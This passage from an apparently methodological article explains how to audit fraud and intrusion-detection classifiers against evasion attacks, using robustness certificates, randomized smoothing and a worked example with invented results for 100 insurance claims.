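That range doesn't apply to real attacks, because the certified set leaves out many valid changes. It holds fixed all the features that the sender influences indirectly, which are 7 of 25 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 32 of 83 on RT-IoT2022. A sender who changes packet counts may also change some of these features, such as flow rates, and so leave the certified set. Attackers can also make much larger changes, as in the earlier example, where the valid evasion cut the number of connections from ten to four, a reduction of 60%.

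The limit of 0.05 is also unclear, because Li describes the features as scaled to their ranges in one place and standardized in another. It could mean 5% of a feature's range or 5% of its standard deviation.

Other researchers have designed certificates for traffic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BARS* that existing methods suit traffic poorly, partly because traffic features differ so much in kind. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) certify models against changes that attackers make to packets, such as padding, delays and dummy packets. This brings the certificate closer to what an attacker does, but an auditor would still have to check whether the permitted amounts of padding and delay are large enough.

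For medical claims, the auditor could define the set of changes by cost. A certificate covering every change that costs less than the claim pays would show that no one can profit by altering that claim. Smoothing doesn't directly provide such a certificate, but other methods might for simple models. In the traffic example with a cap of 150 bytes per connection, a short formula was enough to prove that no valid evasion existed.

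A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed system, so it does not cover the ordinary model if the owner continues to run that instead. Li's method runs the language model 200 times to certify each record, which is too slow for real-time use.

A smoothed system can be weaker in use than its certificates suggest if it draws new noise for every query. Suppose an altered input has a 5% chance of fooling it on each attempt. An attacker who tries 20 times then has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) measured this effect on small photographs. The accuracy of randomized smoothing fell as the attacker made more attempts, while a version that used no randomness when answering queries kept the same accuracy.

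Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the settings giving high certified robustness were very different from those that stopped practical black-box attacks while keeping the classifier accurate. An owner who chooses settings only to maximize certified robustness may therefore get a worse defence against practical attacks.

### An audit of 100 claims

Suppose the tester takes 100 false claims that the insurer's model correctly flags, and gets these invented results.

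| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| General-purpose search fools the model | 90 |
| General-purpose search finds a valid evasion | 12 |
| Rule-based attack fools the model | 30 |
| Rule-based attack finds a valid evasion | 24 |
| Both attacks find a valid evasion | 5 |
| A certificate covers every valid change | 20 |

The two attacks together found valid evasions for 12 + 24 − 5 = 31 claims, so at least 31% of the claims are vulnerable. The certificate proves that 20 claims have no valid evasion, so at most 80% are vulnerable. The other 49 claims are unresolved.

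General-purpose search's raw rate of 90% is higher than the true rate, and the rule-based attack's raw rate of 30% is lower. The 30% includes six invalid results but leaves out seven claims for which only general-purpose search found a valid evasion.

The tester can use the certificate to check the other results. General-purpose search failed on only ten claims, so it must have found evasions for at least ten of the 20 certified ones. This is possible if it used invalid changes outside the certified set. But an apparently valid evasion for a certified claim would mean there was an error in the validity test, the certificate or the code.

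The overlap between the attacks gives only a guess at the true number of vulnerable claims. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. The same formula gives 12 × 24 / 5, or about 58 claims. This assumes that success with one attack doesn't affect the chance of success with the other. Some claims are probably easy for both attacks, which makes the estimate too low, while attacks that try very different changes can make it too high. An overlap of five is also very small, so the 58 shouldn't replace the range of 31 to 80.

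Errors in the validity test can lower the bottom of the range. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of invalid claims. It rejected 78 of the search's 90 results, so about four of the 12 it accepted are probably invalid too. The rule-based attack produced far fewer invalid claims, so the same error rate would probably leave less than one among its 24. The lower limit would then fall to about 27. An expert could fix this by checking one evasion for each of the 31 claims, which is much less work than checking all 120 results.

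If the test instead rejects some valid claims, the lower limit is still correct, but it is lower than it needs to be.

The limits of 31% and 80% apply to these 100 claims. If these claims are a random sample of the false claims that the model catches, the 95% confidence intervals are about 23% to 41% for the lower limit and 71% to 87% for the upper limit. A cautious range for all such claims is therefore 23% to 87%.

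This is enough for some decisions. An insurer that would replace the model if more than 10% of false claims could escape can stop testing and replace it. If the threshold is 25%, the sample only just exceeds it, and the insurer might want to test more claims. If the threshold is 50%, the insurer needs more attacks or more certificates for the 49 unresolved claims.

Costs can also change the result. If the evasions for six of the 31 claims cost more than the claims pay, the tester has found profitable evasions for only 25. The upper limit stays at 80, because the attacks may have missed cheaper evasions for those six claims and others.

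### What to report

A reader can interpret the audit only if the report includes the following:

- The permitted set for each attack and certificate, with the features that could change, the limits on each one and the rules that connect them. "Small changes" isn't enough.
- The validity test and its two error rates, which are how often it rejects real claims and how often it accepts claims that an expert knows are invalid.
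- The raw and valid success rates for each attack, as shares of the same 100 claims, and the number of claims for which at least one attack found a valid evasion.
- The search effort, including the number of steps, restarts and queries, and whether the attack was still finding new evasions when it stopped.
- The valid changes that nobody tried. For the insurer, these might include splitting a claim between two clinics or slowly changing a clinic's billing habits over a year.
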